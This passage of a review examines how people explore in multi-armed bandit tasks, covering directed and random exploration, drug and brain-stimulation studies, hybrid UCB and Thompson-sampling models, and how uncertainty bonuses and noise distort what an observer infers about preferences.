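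Their participants picked apples from three trees, trying to collect large ones. Before choosing, they saw three apples from some trees, one from others and none from a novel tree. The single apple they saw from a low-value tree was smaller than all the others. As in the Horizon Task, participants had either one pick or six, and the analysis used the first pick. Each set of trees appeared twice, so the researchers could check whether people repeated their choices.

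With six picks ahead, participants chose the novel tree more often (p = 0.022), and also the low-value tree, though only just detectably (p = 0.049). The best of twelve fitted models included both heuristics. It predicted 55 per cent of choices that the researchers had held back from the fitting, where guessing would get 33 per cent. The model mixes blind choice with whatever else determines the decision:

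P(a) = (1 − ε) · P₀(a) + ε/3

Here P₀(a) is the probability of choosing tree a when the choice depends on value, uncertainty and novelty, and ε is the share of choices that don't depend on any of them.

The best model of the apple task gave the untried tree a bonus but had no bonus that grew with uncertainty. The rest of its exploration came from Thompson sampling, in which the chooser draws a random guess about each option from her current beliefs and takes the option with the highest guess. This does not mean that the bonus found in the Horizon Task is a preference for novelty, because participants there have already played both machines. The apple task does not rule out an uncertainty bonus either, because a model with that bonus and both heuristics came second.

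Blind choice puts a ceiling on the differences an observer can infer between options, whereas ordinary noise shrinks them all by the same factor. If there are two options, the noise scale is 8 and the rate of blind choice, ε, is 0.1 (about the average in this study), the worse option gets at least 5 per cent of choices however bad it is. An observer who knows the noise scale but not ε will never infer a gap of more than about 24 points. A true gap of 40 will look like 23, so the observer will underestimate strong dislikes in particular.

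Dubois and colleagues also tested the effects of drugs by dividing their 60 participants into three equal groups. They later excluded one person who had not engaged with the task. One group took 40 milligrams of propranolol, which blocks some receptors for the chemical messenger noradrenaline. Another took 400 milligrams of amisulpride, which blocks some receptors for dopamine, a related messenger. The third took a placebo. Compared with the placebo group, the propranolol group chose the low-value tree less often (by 0.65 standard deviations), repeated their choices more consistently (by 0.79) and had a lower fitted ε (by 0.71). Neither drug detectably changed novelty seeking, and amisulpride did not change blind choice either.

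Propranolol lowered ε overall, but that alone doesn't show that noradrenaline controls a form of exploration, because random exploration is the part of variability that rises with the horizon. The study found no clear sign that the drug changed how the horizon affected ε (p = 0.28) or choices of the low-value tree (p = 0.126), though the interaction was narrowly significant for consistency (p = 0.042). A drug that simply made people less erratic would produce much of this pattern. Dubois and colleagues argue that blind choices were not mere slips, because they rose with the horizon and took no less time than others. That is some evidence that people explore blindly, but it doesn't show that propranolol acts on the exploratory part of variability.

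### Playing to lose less

Sometimes every option is unpleasant, as when a driver chooses between a jammed road and an unfamiliar one. Krueger, Wilson and Cohen (2017), in *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses*, compared the usual Horizon Task with a version in which players lost points. They had 39 people play 160 games of each version, and excluded five who played at or near chance.

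Machines that take away 40 and 60 points per play are equivalent to machines that give 60 and 40 points, minus a fixed 100 points per play, so a participant who cares only about her total should explore equally in both versions.

Participants chose the lesser-known machine more often with six choices left (p = 0.0039), and the increase was about the same for gains and losses (interaction p = 0.54). Their choices of the worse-looking machine also rose strongly with the horizon and did not differ detectably between the gain and loss versions (p = 0.30).

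When playing for losses, participants leaned more towards the lesser-known machine in both the one-choice games and the long ones. The evidence from simple proportions is weak (p = 0.046 in a one-sided test), but the fitted model gave a 98.7 per cent probability that the bonus was higher for losses. In the previous section's notation, losses raised a, the lean a participant shows at any horizon, and left e, the lean she adds when she can use the information, about the same.

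An observer who could hold the driver's knowledge constant could tell the two changes apart by watching her until her last day in the job. If losses raised e, she would try the unfamiliar road more often while she had months of commuting ahead, but the extra trips would stop by her last day. If losses raised a, the extra trips would continue through the last day and look like a settled liking for the unfamiliar road. An observer who saw only her early weeks could not tell the two changes apart, and might call her more curious about bad roads than about good ones when she is equally curious about both.

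The rise in a also does not necessarily mean that participants liked the uncertain machine more. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose, because each further point gained or lost matters less to them. If this explained why participants leaned towards the uncertain machine, they should have done so less as losses grew, because the curve relating points to their subjective value flattens out. But Krueger and colleagues found that participants leaned more towards the uncertain machine when losses were around 60 points than when they were around 40 (p = 0.020).

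They explain this by what participants expect before a game starts. Someone might expect to lose 40 points per play on any machine, and give that expectation the weight of one play. If she then loses 60 on her single play of one machine and an average of 60 over three plays of another, she will expect to lose 50 on the first and 55 on the second, so she favours the lesser-known machine by 5 points. With losses around 40, the effect disappears because the machines are no worse than she expected. For gains, the same reasoning predicts that she will turn away from the lesser-known machine as payoffs rise. The data trended in that direction, but not significantly (p = 0.072).

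If this is right, the participant leans toward the lesser-known machine because of her value estimates. An observer would be correct to conclude that she expects to lose less on it, but wrong to treat this as a lasting preference, because a few more plays would correct her expectation. Whether a real taste for uncertainty itself should count as a preference is a separate question.

### Impatience

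Exploring costs something now and pays later, so impatient people should do less of it. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues tested this by giving their 82 students a questionnaire with 27 choices such as 11 dollars today or 30 dollars in a week. One student in four drew a card that made one of the answers count for real money. From the answers the researchers estimated how steeply each student discounts delayed rewards, using

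V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the amount, D the delay in days and V what the delayed amount is worth today. A larger k means more impatience. The average k was about 0.03, at which 30 dollars in a week is worth a little under 25 dollars now.

As the theory predicted, students with a higher k showed less directed exploration (r = −0.30, p = 0.007), while random exploration had no detectable relation to k (r = 0.04, p = 0.72). But directed exploration here is the proportion of choices of the lesser-known machine with six choices left minus the proportion with one choice left, and the theory predicted a relation between k and the first proportion. Instead, impatient and patient students chose the lesser-known machine equally often with six choices left (r = −0.01), and impatient students chose it more often with one choice left (r = 0.35, p = 0.001).

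The spreads reported in the paper show that impatience's link with the one-choice games accounts for nearly all of the −0.30, and its link with the six-choice games for almost none. Impatient people picked the uncertain machine more often in the one-choice games, where information was useless, and this left less room for an increase in the six-choice games. So these data do not show that impatient people gave up information when it was useful.

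Sadeghiyeh and colleagues suggest that impatient people also like risk. In the one-choice games only the liking for risk would affect choices, while in the long games weaker curiosity would cancel its effect. This is plausible, but they did not measure attitudes to risk. The original theory has a further problem, because a whole game lasts well under a minute and someone who discounts at 3 per cent a day has practically no reason to discount a payoff ten seconds away. If impatience does affect exploration in this task, it probably does so through some broader trait.

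In the long games, students' patience showed no connection with their interest in the lesser-known machine. In the one-choice games, impatient students chose that machine more often, so an observer who watched only those games might mistake them for the keen explorers.

### From selective effects to separate mechanisms

Zajkowski and colleagues conclude that directed and random exploration depend on at least partly separate brain systems. If a single drive set both, an observer could estimate someone's information bonus from how erratic her choices are. But across 277 people who had played the Horizon Task, the two were only loosely correlated (r = 0.29), so either one accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in the other. The same researchers suggest that a shared drive could still influence both kinds of exploration, with separate systems carrying them out.

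The stimulation result alone would not establish separate systems for directed and random exploration, because the measure of directed exploration might simply be more fragile and show any disturbance of the brain first. But atomoxetine changed the noise and left the bonus unchanged. Together, the two results form a double dissociation, which fragility in one measure cannot explain.

However, each half of it depends on a null result from a small sample. An experiment that compares 25 people with themselves has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 0.6 standard deviations. The reported statistics imply that stimulation changed the horizon effect by about 0.45 standard deviations for directed exploration and about 0.22 for random exploration, ignoring sign. Only the first change was statistically significant, but that doesn't prove that the two differ. The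 impatience study was larger, but the correlation of 0.04 it found between impatience and random exploration is compatible with true values from about −0.18 to 0.25.

Atomoxetine also raises dopamine in the front of the brain, but Warren and colleagues warn against taking their null result for directed exploration as evidence that dopamine plays no part in it. Their warning looks sensible given *Catecholamine precursor modulation of human exploration*, where a large sample took tyrosine, which the body uses to make both dopamine and noradrenaline. Directed exploration fell in the best-fitting model.

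Results from other tasks are inconsistent too. In *Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff*, Cremer, Kalbe and colleagues (2022) gave 69 people propranolol, amisulpride or a placebo, in the same doses as Dubois and colleagues. Participants harvested a virtual apple tree whose yield kept falling, and decided when to spend time travelling to the next. Propranolol made their choices depend less on value, whereas it had made people more consistent in Dubois and colleagues' apple task. Amisulpride, which had little effect in that task, made participants more sensitive to yields and travel times. People can leave a depleted tree without wanting information, so the two tasks may measure different things under the name of exploration. If so, a drug effect found in one of them is a poor guide to exploration in general.

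Timokhov, Timashkov and Zinchenko (2025), in *No effect of preliminarily simulated cathodal HD-tDCS on the frontopolar cortex*, also targeted the right frontopolar cortex, using a weak electric current intended to inhibit it. Their 42 participants learned which buttons went with which numbers and had to notice when the rule changed. Stimulation did not alter the number of exploratory trials (p = 0.70). It also produced no measurable change in blood oxygen over the stimulated area, so the current may have been too weak to have an effect. The task did not separate directed from random exploration, and the researchers had predicted that inhibition would increase exploration rather than reduce it. Their null result is therefore weak evidence against the magnetic stimulation finding, which still needs a larger replication in the Horizon Task.

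## Two-armed bandits in which uncertainty changes from trial to trial

The Horizon Task uses only the first free choice of each game, but most everyday choices come later. A diner in her second week has eaten some dishes five times and others once, and every dinner changes what she knows. To study exploration across a whole series of choices, Samuel Gershman and his colleagues at Harvard University calculate how uncertain a participant should be before each choice, then test whether her choices depend on that uncertainty.

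The calculation assumes that she learns as well as anyone could. Take an arm whose payoffs vary around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 4 points, in a task where the averages themselves vary from arm to arm with a standard deviation of 10. Before she has played the arm, her value estimate is 0 and her uncertainty, σ, is 10. Each play moves the estimate towards the payoff she has just seen by the fraction

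α = σ² / (σ² + 16)

and reduces σ² by the same fraction. The first play moves her estimate 86 per cent of the way and cuts her uncertainty from 10 to 3.7. The second cuts it to 2.7, and after eight plays it is 1.4. Her estimate and uncertainty for the other arm stay as they were. Engineers know this procedure as the Kalman filter. The σ in it measures how unsure she is about the arm's average, which more plays can cure. The payoffs go on varying by 4 points however well she knows the arm.

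### Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling

Computer scientists have two well-known rules for using σ in a choice. The upper confidence bound rule gives each option the score

Q(a) + θ · σ(a)

and takes the option with the highest score. Q(a) is the value estimate and θ sets how much the chooser cares about uncertainty. The name comes from statistics, where an estimate plus some multiple of its uncertainty marks the top of a confidence interval. This is directed exploration with an information bonus of a definite size. Suppose the diner rates chicken at 70 with an uncertainty of 2, and curry at 68 with an uncertainty of 6. With θ = 1, chicken scores 72 and curry 74, so she orders curry. If she goes on rating it at 68 as she gets to know it, its score sinks towards 68 and she returns to chicken.

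Thompson sampling, which also appeared in the best model of Dubois and colleagues' apple task, adds no bonus. It draws a random value for each option and chooses the option with the highest draw. The diner's draws for chicken have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2, and those for curry have a mean of 68 and a standard deviation of 6. The difference between the draws has a standard deviation of √(2² + 6²), or about 6.3, so she chooses curry at 38 per cent of dinners. Once she knows both dishes well enough that each standard deviation is 1, that falls to 8 per cent, because the noise shrinks automatically with her uncertainty.

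With two options, Thompson sampling is always more likely to choose the one with the higher value estimate. Wang, Lak and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*, point out that this no longer holds with three or more. Suppose a diner rates two familiar dishes at 70 with no uncertainty, and a third at 69 with an uncertainty of 5. Her draw for the third dish exceeds 70 at 42 per cent of dinners, which leaves 29 per cent for each familiar dish. She therefore orders her lowest-rated dish most often, even though uncertainty earns no bonus. This reversal can occur only when the noise differs between options.

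### A model with both

Gershman's hybrid model includes both rules and gives the probability of choosing option 1 over option 2 as

P(choose 1) = Φ(w1·V + w2·RU + w3·V/TU)

where

- V = Q(1) − Q(2) is the difference between the two value estimates;
- RU = σ(1) − σ(2) is the relative uncertainty, positive when she knows less about option 1;
- TU = √(σ(1)² + σ(2)²) is the total uncertainty;
- w1, w2 and w3 are weights that the researchers estimate from the choices;
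- Φ converts the sum into a probability, using the cumulative Gaussian curve. Φ(0) is 50 per cent, Φ(1) is 84 per cent and Φ(2) is 98 per cent.

The first term represents choice by value with constant noise, much like the Boltzmann model. The second is the uncertainty bonus, and the third comes from Thompson sampling, in which the probability that one draw exceeds the other is exactly Φ(V/TU). Setting w3 to zero reduces the model to an upper confidence bound rule with constant noise, while setting w2 to zero removes the bonus.

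As in the Horizon Task, a bonus shifts the S-shaped choice curve sideways and noise flattens it. Relative uncertainty produces the shift, because it adds the same amount to the sum at every value of V. Total uncertainty only divides V, so it changes the curve's slope but not its height at V = 0.

An example with invented weights shows how much this can matter. Let w1 = 0.1, w2 = 0.8 and w3 = 1. The chooser believes that option 1 is worse by 2 points, and her uncertainties are 4 for option 1 and 3 for option 2. Then RU is 1, TU is 5, and

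P(choose 1) = Φ(−0.2 + 0.8 − 0.4) = Φ(0.2) = 0.58

She picks the option she thinks is worse 58 per cent of the time. Later she has played both options more, her uncertainty about each has fallen to 1, and her value estimates happen to be the same as before. Now RU is 0, TU is about 1.41, and

P(choose 1) = Φ(−0.2 + 0 − 1.41) = Φ(−1.61) = 0.05

She appears to have gone from slightly preferring option 1 to almost completely rejecting it, although she has believed throughout that it is 2 points worse.

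### Experiments with safe and risky arms

Gershman (2017), in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration*, reported two experiments. In one, people chose between an arm whose payoff varied and an arm that always paid the same. In the other, both arms varied. Uncertainty shifted the choice curve and changed its slope, and the hybrid model fitted the choices better than either rule alone.

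In the second experiment, participants played 20 blocks of ten choices, with a new pair of arms in each block. Both arms had a payoff variance of 10, so a preference for variable payoffs could not favour either one. Wang and colleagues refitted these data, once with the Kalman filter and once with a learning model based on the brain's dopamine system. The hybrid model fitted best both times (p < 0.01). This agreement is reassuring because Guo and Yu had found in their own task that the estimated bonus depends heavily on the learning model the analyst assumes.

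The reward-information confound remains in these data because participants chose freely throughout. A later version of the task removes much of it by labelling each arm "safe" or "risky". A safe arm pays the same amount every time, a risky arm's payoff varies, and the labels don't indicate which arm pays more. One play reveals a safe arm's payoff, while a risky arm stays somewhat uncertain throughout the block. The experimenter assigns the labels at random, which controls uncertainty while leaving participants free to choose.

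Each arm can be risky or safe, which gives four kinds of block. When only one arm is risky, that arm is more uncertain, and swapping which arm is risky reverses the sign of relative uncertainty but leaves total uncertainty the same on average. Total uncertainty is higher when both arms are risky than when both are safe, while relative uncertainty is about the same. The upper confidence bound rule predicts that the choice curve shifts sideways between the two blocks with one risky arm, and Thompson sampling predicts that its slope changes between the block with two risky arms and the block with two safe ones.

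*Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* (Tomov, Truong and colleagues, 2020) used this task with 31 people in a brain scanner. Each person played 32 blocks of ten choices, with two seconds per choice. When one arm was risky and the other safe, the curve shifted towards the risky arm, as predicted (F(1,9711) = 21.0, p = 0.000005). The slope was shallower with two risky arms than with two safe ones, but the difference did not reach the usual threshold for significance (F(1,9711) = 3.4, p = 0.07).

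A larger online study provides stronger evidence for the slope effect. For *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras recruited people who had put their genetic test results in a public database, and analysed the choices of 116 of them.

| Comparison | Effect on the curve's position | Effect on its slope |
|---|---|---|
| Which arm is risky (relative uncertainty) | F = 40.46, p < 0.001 | p = 0.08 |
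| Two risky arms or two safe ones (total uncertainty) | p = 0.25 | F = 71.65, p < 0.001 |

A shallower slope with two risky arms need not mean that people were exploring. Participants have to keep track of two averages when both arms are risky, but only have to remember two numbers when both are safe. If they track the averages badly, their estimates will differ from the ideal learner's, and the mismatch will look like noise. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras raise this possibility and answer that models with the V/TU term fit better than models without it. This answer is only partly convincing, because V/TU is smaller in the blocks with two risky arms, so any extra variability in those blocks, including from poor learning, would give that term some weight. The distinction matters little for an observer, who in either case learns less about value from choices between two poorly known options.

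The genetic results are tentative, because associations between single genes and behaviour in samples of this size often fail to replicate. One of them still illustrates the difference between decision noise and random exploration. Carriers of one variant of a gene that affects dopamine in the front of the brain had more decision noise, choosing more erratically in all four kinds of block, but they did not show more random exploration, because their variability did not respond more to total uncertainty.

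### Where the two uncertainties appear in the brain

Tomov and colleagues also looked for brain activity that tracked each kind of uncertainty, including in two regions that an earlier study had identified. In the right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex (the frontopolar region that Zajkowski and colleagues stimulated), activity rose with relative uncertainty (p = 0.003) but not detectably with total uncertainty (p = 0.58). In the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is further back, activity rose with total uncertainty (p = 0.002) but not detectably with relative uncertainty (p = 0.48).

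They then used the activity to estimate each participant's uncertainty on each trial, and added these estimates to the choice model. If a participant's sense of her own uncertainty differs from the ideal learner's, her brain activity might predict choices that the ideal learner's uncertainty does not. The estimates of total uncertainty from the dorsolateral region improved the model considerably, lowering its Bayesian information criterion (lower is better) from 6410 to 6359. The estimates of relative uncertainty from the frontopolar region lowered it only to 6407.

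The evidence for both regions is therefore incomplete. The frontopolar signal was specific to relative uncertainty, but it did little to improve predictions of choices, and a whole-brain search did not find it after correction for multiple comparisons. The dorsolateral signal predicted choices well, but its responses to the two kinds of uncertainty did not differ significantly in a direct comparison (p = 0.09). The stimulation experiment by Zajkowski and colleagues adds causal evidence for the frontopolar region. Tomov and colleagues propose a matching experiment for the dorsolateral region, where disruption should change random exploration but not directed exploration.

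The scans also provide some evidence on whether people actually draw values from their beliefs or only choose as if they did. No brain region tracked V/TU, the quantity in the formula. But a signal in the motor cortex that tracked the whole sum inside Φ became more variable as total uncertainty rose (p = 0.05). Sampling would produce this pattern, though the evidence is weak.

### Why early choices mislead most

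An observer who assumes constant noise, as the Boltzmann model does, has one slope for the whole record and no sideways shift. Suppose he watches the chooser with the invented weights and has set his noise level to read her late choices correctly. She chooses option 1 in 5 per cent of late trials, so he infers that she thinks it is worse by 2 points. She chose it in 58 per cent of early trials, so he infers that she thought it was better by about 0.25 points. Without an uncertainty bonus, she would have chosen it in 27 per cent of early trials, and he would have inferred that she thought it was worse by 0.74 points. In this case the extra noise hides more than half of her preference, and the bonus reverses what is left.

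He does no better with a slope halfway between the early and late ones, again with no bonus. He infers a gap of 1.1 points early on and 2.9 points later, although her belief is the same. He will report that her preference grows stronger with experience, when only her knowledge has grown.

The errors are largest at the start, where uncertainty falls fastest, but they peak on different trials. Before the first choice, both arms are equally unknown, so total uncertainty is highest and relative uncertainty is zero. One play then creates a large difference in uncertainty between the arm she has tried and the one she hasn't, so the bonus affects the second choice most. Her value estimates are also least accurate at this stage.

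We can put approximate numbers on this for real participants using the weights that Tomov and colleagues estimated, which were w1 = 0.166, w2 = 0.175 and w3 = 0.005. The ratio w2/w1 is about 1, so each point of relative uncertainty counted for about as much as one point of expected payoff. Suppose a participant has played the safe arm once, so she knows exactly what it pays, and she expects the same payoff from the risky arm. The observer knows her constant noise level, which is 1/w1 or about 6 points, but does not know about the bonus.

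| Earlier plays of the risky arm | Her uncertainty about it | How often she chooses it | Advantage the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 96% | 10.5 points |
| 1 | 3.7 | 74% | 3.9 points |
| 2 | 2.7 | 68% | 2.9 points |
| 4 | 2.0 | 63% | 2.1 points |
| 8 | 1.4 | 60% | 1.5 points |

The true advantage is zero in every row. Most of the error disappears after a single play, and what remains shrinks slowly.

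The third weight is far smaller than the one in the invented example. With w3 = 0.005, total uncertainty would have to fall below about 0.3 points before the third term increased the effect of value by a tenth, and ten plays of a risky arm do not bring it that low. By these estimates, changing noise matters in this task mainly when both arms are safe and the participant has tried each of them. In other cases, the bonus causes most of the error in inferred preferences. This may be particular to a task that mixes safe and risky arms, since the hybrid model also fitted best in Gershman's second experiment, where both arms varied.

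Among the 31 participants, those with a higher w2 found the better arm more often (r = 0.47, p = 0.008), as did those with a higher w3 (r = 0.53, p = 0.002). People who departed further from the constant-noise assumption thus tended to do better, so errors in inferring preferences would not be confined to careless or confused choosers.

Some of what the table counts as exploration could be a real preference for variable payoffs. Tomov and colleagues did not separate uncertainty about an arm's average payoff from the variability of its payoffs, and someone who enjoys surprises would lean towards the risky arm too. However, most research on risk finds that people prefer safe options, which would make the measured uncertainty bonus too small. A long block could help distinguish the two explanations, because an uncertainty bonus fades with experience while a taste for surprises persists, but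 ten choices leave little time for that difference to show.

The hybrid model also has fixed weights, so it doesn't adjust for how many choices remain, although the Horizon Task shows that people do. Wang and colleagues consider this mostly harmless in blocks of ten. Ger, Nachmani and colleagues (2024) give some reason to doubt that in *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters*. They trained a neural network on simulated choosers whose parameters changed over time, then used it to estimate the parameters of the 44 people in one of Gershman's experiments. The estimates suggested that people's exploration strategies changed with the phase of the task and its difficulty. If so, an observer who corrects for uncertainty with one set of weights will still make some errors that depend on when in the task the choices were made.

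### Why the source of uncertainty matters

The rules above treat all uncertainty the same, whatever its source. Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, argues that a good chooser would distinguish between sources. Suppose the diner's curry is excellent one night and dull the next because it depends on the day's catch, while the noodles keep changing because the kitchen is revising the recipe. She may be equally unsure about both. But she would learn mostly about that day's fish by ordering the curry again, whereas ordering the noodles again would show her what the recipe is like now.

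Piray uses the word stochasticity for variation like that of the curry, where each payoff is a noisy sign of an underlying value, and volatility for drift in the underlying value itself. The Kalman filter shows why they differ. If σ² is the variance of the diner's current belief, v the variance that drift adds before the next plate and s the variance of the noise, then one more plate changes her estimate by an amount with a standard deviation of

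(σ² + v) / √(σ² + v + s)

With an uncertainty of 4 points, no drift and a noise variance of 16, this comes to 2.8 points. Raising the noise variance to 100 reduces it to 1.5, while adding drift with a variance of 16 to the original case raises it to 4.6. Ordering a plate for the information isn't worthwhile if tasting it can hardly change her mind.

To make this exact, Piray uses a thought experiment from the statistician John Gittins. A chooser faces a single arm and may play it as long as she likes, or give it up permanently in return for a fixed salary. The salary at which she is just willing to give it up measures what the arm is worth to her, and it equals

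m + B

where m is her value estimate and B is the exploration bonus. Piray proves that, for a given current uncertainty, B never rises as stochasticity increases and never falls as volatility increases. The first proof observes that someone with clean observations could always add noise to them and imitate the person with noisy ones, so the noisy observations cannot be worth more. The second relies on the option to quit. If an arm's value may have moved a long way, she can keep it when it has moved up and leave when it has moved down, so wider movement can only help her.

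The condition "for a given current uncertainty" matters in practice because a noisy arm also stays uncertain for longer, which pushes the bonus back up. In some of Piray's simulations of complete sequences, this second effect was larger, so the theorem does not imply that people will explore noisy arms less overall.

Simulations also show how much payoff is lost by ignoring the distinction. Piray ran several rules on four-armed bandits for 200 choices and measured their regret, the payoff lost by not always choosing the best arm, with later losses counting for less. CAUSE, Piray's own rule, has a bonus that responds to volatility and stochasticity separately.

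| Rule | Volatility and stochasticity differ between arms | Only stochasticity differs | Only volatility differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exploration | 59.5 | 84.5 | 323.3 |
| Thompson sampling | 56.7 | 104.8 | 141.8 |
| Upper confidence bound | 47.4 | 100.1 | 139.5 |
| CAUSE | 39.2 | 74.0 | 103.3 |

When the arms differed only in stochasticity, both standard rules did worse than never exploring, because they kept returning to arms whose uncertainty came only from noise.

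To work out the size of the diner's bonus, an observer would therefore need to know not only how unsure she is but also why she thinks she is unsure. In another simulation, an agent that mistook noise for change explored the noisiest arms 2.6 times as often as an agent that judged both noise and change correctly. To someone who saw only its choices, it would seem to prefer erratic options.

All of this concerns ideal or simulated choosers. Piray states that, as far as is known, nobody has tested the predictions about exploration on people. Large behavioural experiments have tested a related claim about learning, that people should revise their estimates faster when values drift and more slowly when payoffs are noisy. Fan, Gershman and Phelps (2023), in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, come closer to testing the predictions about exploration. Across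 two studies with 985 participants, they found a mixture of directed, random and undirected exploration when volatility was the source of uncertainty. This result extends the hybrid account to drifting payoffs, though studies using other tasks with changing payoffs have found no bonus at all. It does not show whether people would explore less if the same amount of uncertainty came from noise.

Before the first choice in a mixed block, a participant is equally uncertain about the safe and risky arms, so the hybrid model predicts no preference between them. By Piray's reasoning, however, the participant should try the safe arm first, because a single play reveals exactly what it pays. Tomov and colleagues pool all ten choices in a block when they report shifts, so these shifts do not show which arm people tried first.

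## Changing payoffs and people who avoid uncertainty

When payoffs drift, people have more reason to explore, because what they learned earlier may no longer hold. But the best-known experiment with drifting payoffs found no information bonus. In *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006) scanned the brains of 14 people while they chose among four slot machines for points they could exchange for money. Each machine's payoffs varied around an average, and the four averages drifted independently. Afterwards, 11 of the 14 said they had sometimes tried different machines to work out which was paying best, and if they had, the analysis should have found a bonus.

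### How a bonus can vanish

Daw and colleagues assumed that players learn by a Kalman filter, as Gershman does, but with drift added. A player's uncertainty about the machines she leaves alone therefore grows, because their averages move unseen. If drift adds a variance of v on each trial, then after n trials without a play an uncertainty of σ becomes

√(σ² + n · v)

With σ = 3 and v = 9, that is 4.2 points after one trial and 9 points after eight. (Later studies of the task include a slow pull back towards a central value, which eventually stops the growth.)

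The researchers then compared three choice rules. One takes the best-looking machine except for an occasional blind choice. Another is the Boltzmann model. The last adds a bonus to the Boltzmann model:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · [Q(a) + φ · σ(a)])

Here φ is the number of bonus points added per point of uncertainty. The Boltzmann model fitted much better than blind choice, but adding the bonus did not improve the fit, because the best-fitting φ was negligible. On 1,515 of 4,161 trials (36 per cent), players chose a machine other than the one they rated highest, and all of these choices count as noise in the model.

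An estimate of zero for φ could mean that an observer has only noise to allow for, but it can also come from two real tendencies that cancel. The reward-information confound makes φ hard to estimate precisely, especially with 14 people, and it lets anything else that goes with familiarity distort the estimate, though it does not by itself push φ towards zero.

Habit goes with familiarity. In a drifting task, the machine a player has just used is usually the one she knows best, so if she tends to repeat her last choice for no particular reason, she looks like someone who shuns uncertainty. Chakroun, Mathar and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, gave the same task to 31 men, 300 choices a day on three days, and added a term for repetition:

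P(a) ∝ exp(β · [Q(a) + φ · σ(a) + ρ · I(a)])

I(a) is 1 for the machine chosen on the previous trial and 0 for the others, so ρ is a bonus for choosing the same machine again. The model with both bonuses predicted choices best on each of the three days, and Chakroun and colleagues report that it also predicts choices best in the 2006 data.

One of their participants, whom they present as representative, had φ = 1.34 and ρ = 4.11. Suppose another machine is 3 points more uncertain than the one he has just played. His curiosity adds 4.0 points to the other machine, and his habit adds 4.1 points to the current one. If his value estimates for the two are equal, he is almost as likely to move as to stay, and an analyst whose model has no term for habit would conclude that he does not care about uncertainty. His curiosity outweighs his habit only when he has neglected a machine for some time. When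 the difference in uncertainty is 10 points, he favours the neglected machine by about 9 points.

### From seeking to avoiding

A bonus could also disappear from a group average because people differ. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012) proposed that an unknown option both attracts people, because it may offer new rewards, and deters them, because it may be dangerous. If some people are mostly attracted and others mostly deterred, the average bonus can be near zero even though nearly everyone responds to uncertainty.

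Paunov, L'Hôtellier and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making*, tested this with a task in which participants chose between two arms in blocks of 96 trials. Each arm's average payoff was 30, 50 or 70 points and jumped to a different level without warning, about once every 24 trials. Payoffs varied around the average with a standard deviation of 10 points in one half of the block and 20 in the other, and a signal on the screen showed which applied. Both arms were always equally noisy, so a taste for variable payoffs could not explain why participants chose one arm over the other.

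To weaken the confound, the researchers set participants' choices on four trials before every eight free ones, so that they sampled either both arms twice or one arm once and the other three times. Participants also occasionally guessed each arm's current level and rated their confidence. The researchers analyzed data from 56 of the 62 volunteers, excluding three who scored no better than chance and three for other reasons. These 56 did eight blocks in one session and four more in a brain scanner, on average ten days later.

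The learning model assigns a probability to each of the three possible levels and defines uncertainty as 1 minus the highest probability. Suppose a participant knows nothing about an arm, and it pays her 68 points. In the quiet half of a block, she should now be 83 per cent sure that its level is 70, so her uncertainty is 0.17. In the noisy half, she should be only 54 per cent sure after the same payoff, so her uncertainty is 0.46.

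Her certainty then decays, because the level may have jumped. The participants chose as if the probability of a jump were 0.16 per trial, nearly four times the true rate of 0.042. At the true rate, someone who was 83 per cent sure of an arm should still be 63 per cent sure after eight trials without choosing it. At the rate the participants seemed to assume, she would be only 39 per cent sure, little better than a one-in-three guess. An observer who knew the true rate but not the one they assumed would greatly overestimate how certain they felt.

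Participants' confidence reports give some independent support for this model. Their guesses matched the model's guesses 61 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Their confidence was loosely correlated with the model's certainty. The correlation averaged 0.30 across participants and was individually significant for 43 of the 56.

Paunov and colleagues then modelled whether each participant repeated their last choice or switched. In blocks held out from the fitting, the full model gave an average probability of 71.8 per cent to the choices people made. Removing one factor at a time from the model shows how much each contributes beyond the others.

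| Factor | Loss in predicted probability when removed (percentage points) | Correlation between the two sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in expected reward | 7.28 | 0.62 |
| Repetition | 5.72 | 0.66 |
| Last payoff better or worse than expected | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Size of that surprise, in either direction | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Relative uncertainty | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.07 | 0.20 |

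Relative uncertainty improved prediction reliably (p = 0.0001), but by only a tenth of a percentage point. Someone predicting the next choice could ignore it, but it is less safe to ignore when inferring what a person likes. The gain is averaged over all trials, including the many in which the participant knew both arms about equally well, while errors in inferring liking are concentrated in choices between a familiar option and an unfamiliar one.

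Participants avoided the uncertain arm slightly on average, with a mean coefficient for relative uncertainty of −0.073. The standard error was 0.028, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.21 across the 56 participants. If the coefficients are normally distributed, roughly a third of participants favoured the uncertain arm and two-thirds avoided it, though some of the variation is estimation error. The individual effects are modest. For someone with a coefficient of 0.2 who is otherwise evenly split between the arms, a one-standard-deviation difference in uncertainty raises the chance of choosing the more uncertain arm from 50 to 55 per cent. By comparison, the average participant repeated their last choice about 75 per cent of the time when all other factors were at their averages.

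Paunov and colleagues describe the individual differences in *Multiple and subject-specific roles* as stable, but a reviewer whose comments eLife published with the paper thought this too liberal. The correlation between sessions was 0.49 for relative uncertainty, which is clearly above zero, but 0.20 for total uncertainty, which is not (p = 0.13). If a person's coefficient for relative uncertainty was one standard deviation above average in the first session, at about +0.14, we would expect it to be only half a standard deviation above average in the second, at about +0.03, so she would barely seek uncertainty. Her actual preference may be more stable than this suggests, because the scanner session had half as many trials and so gave a rougher estimate.

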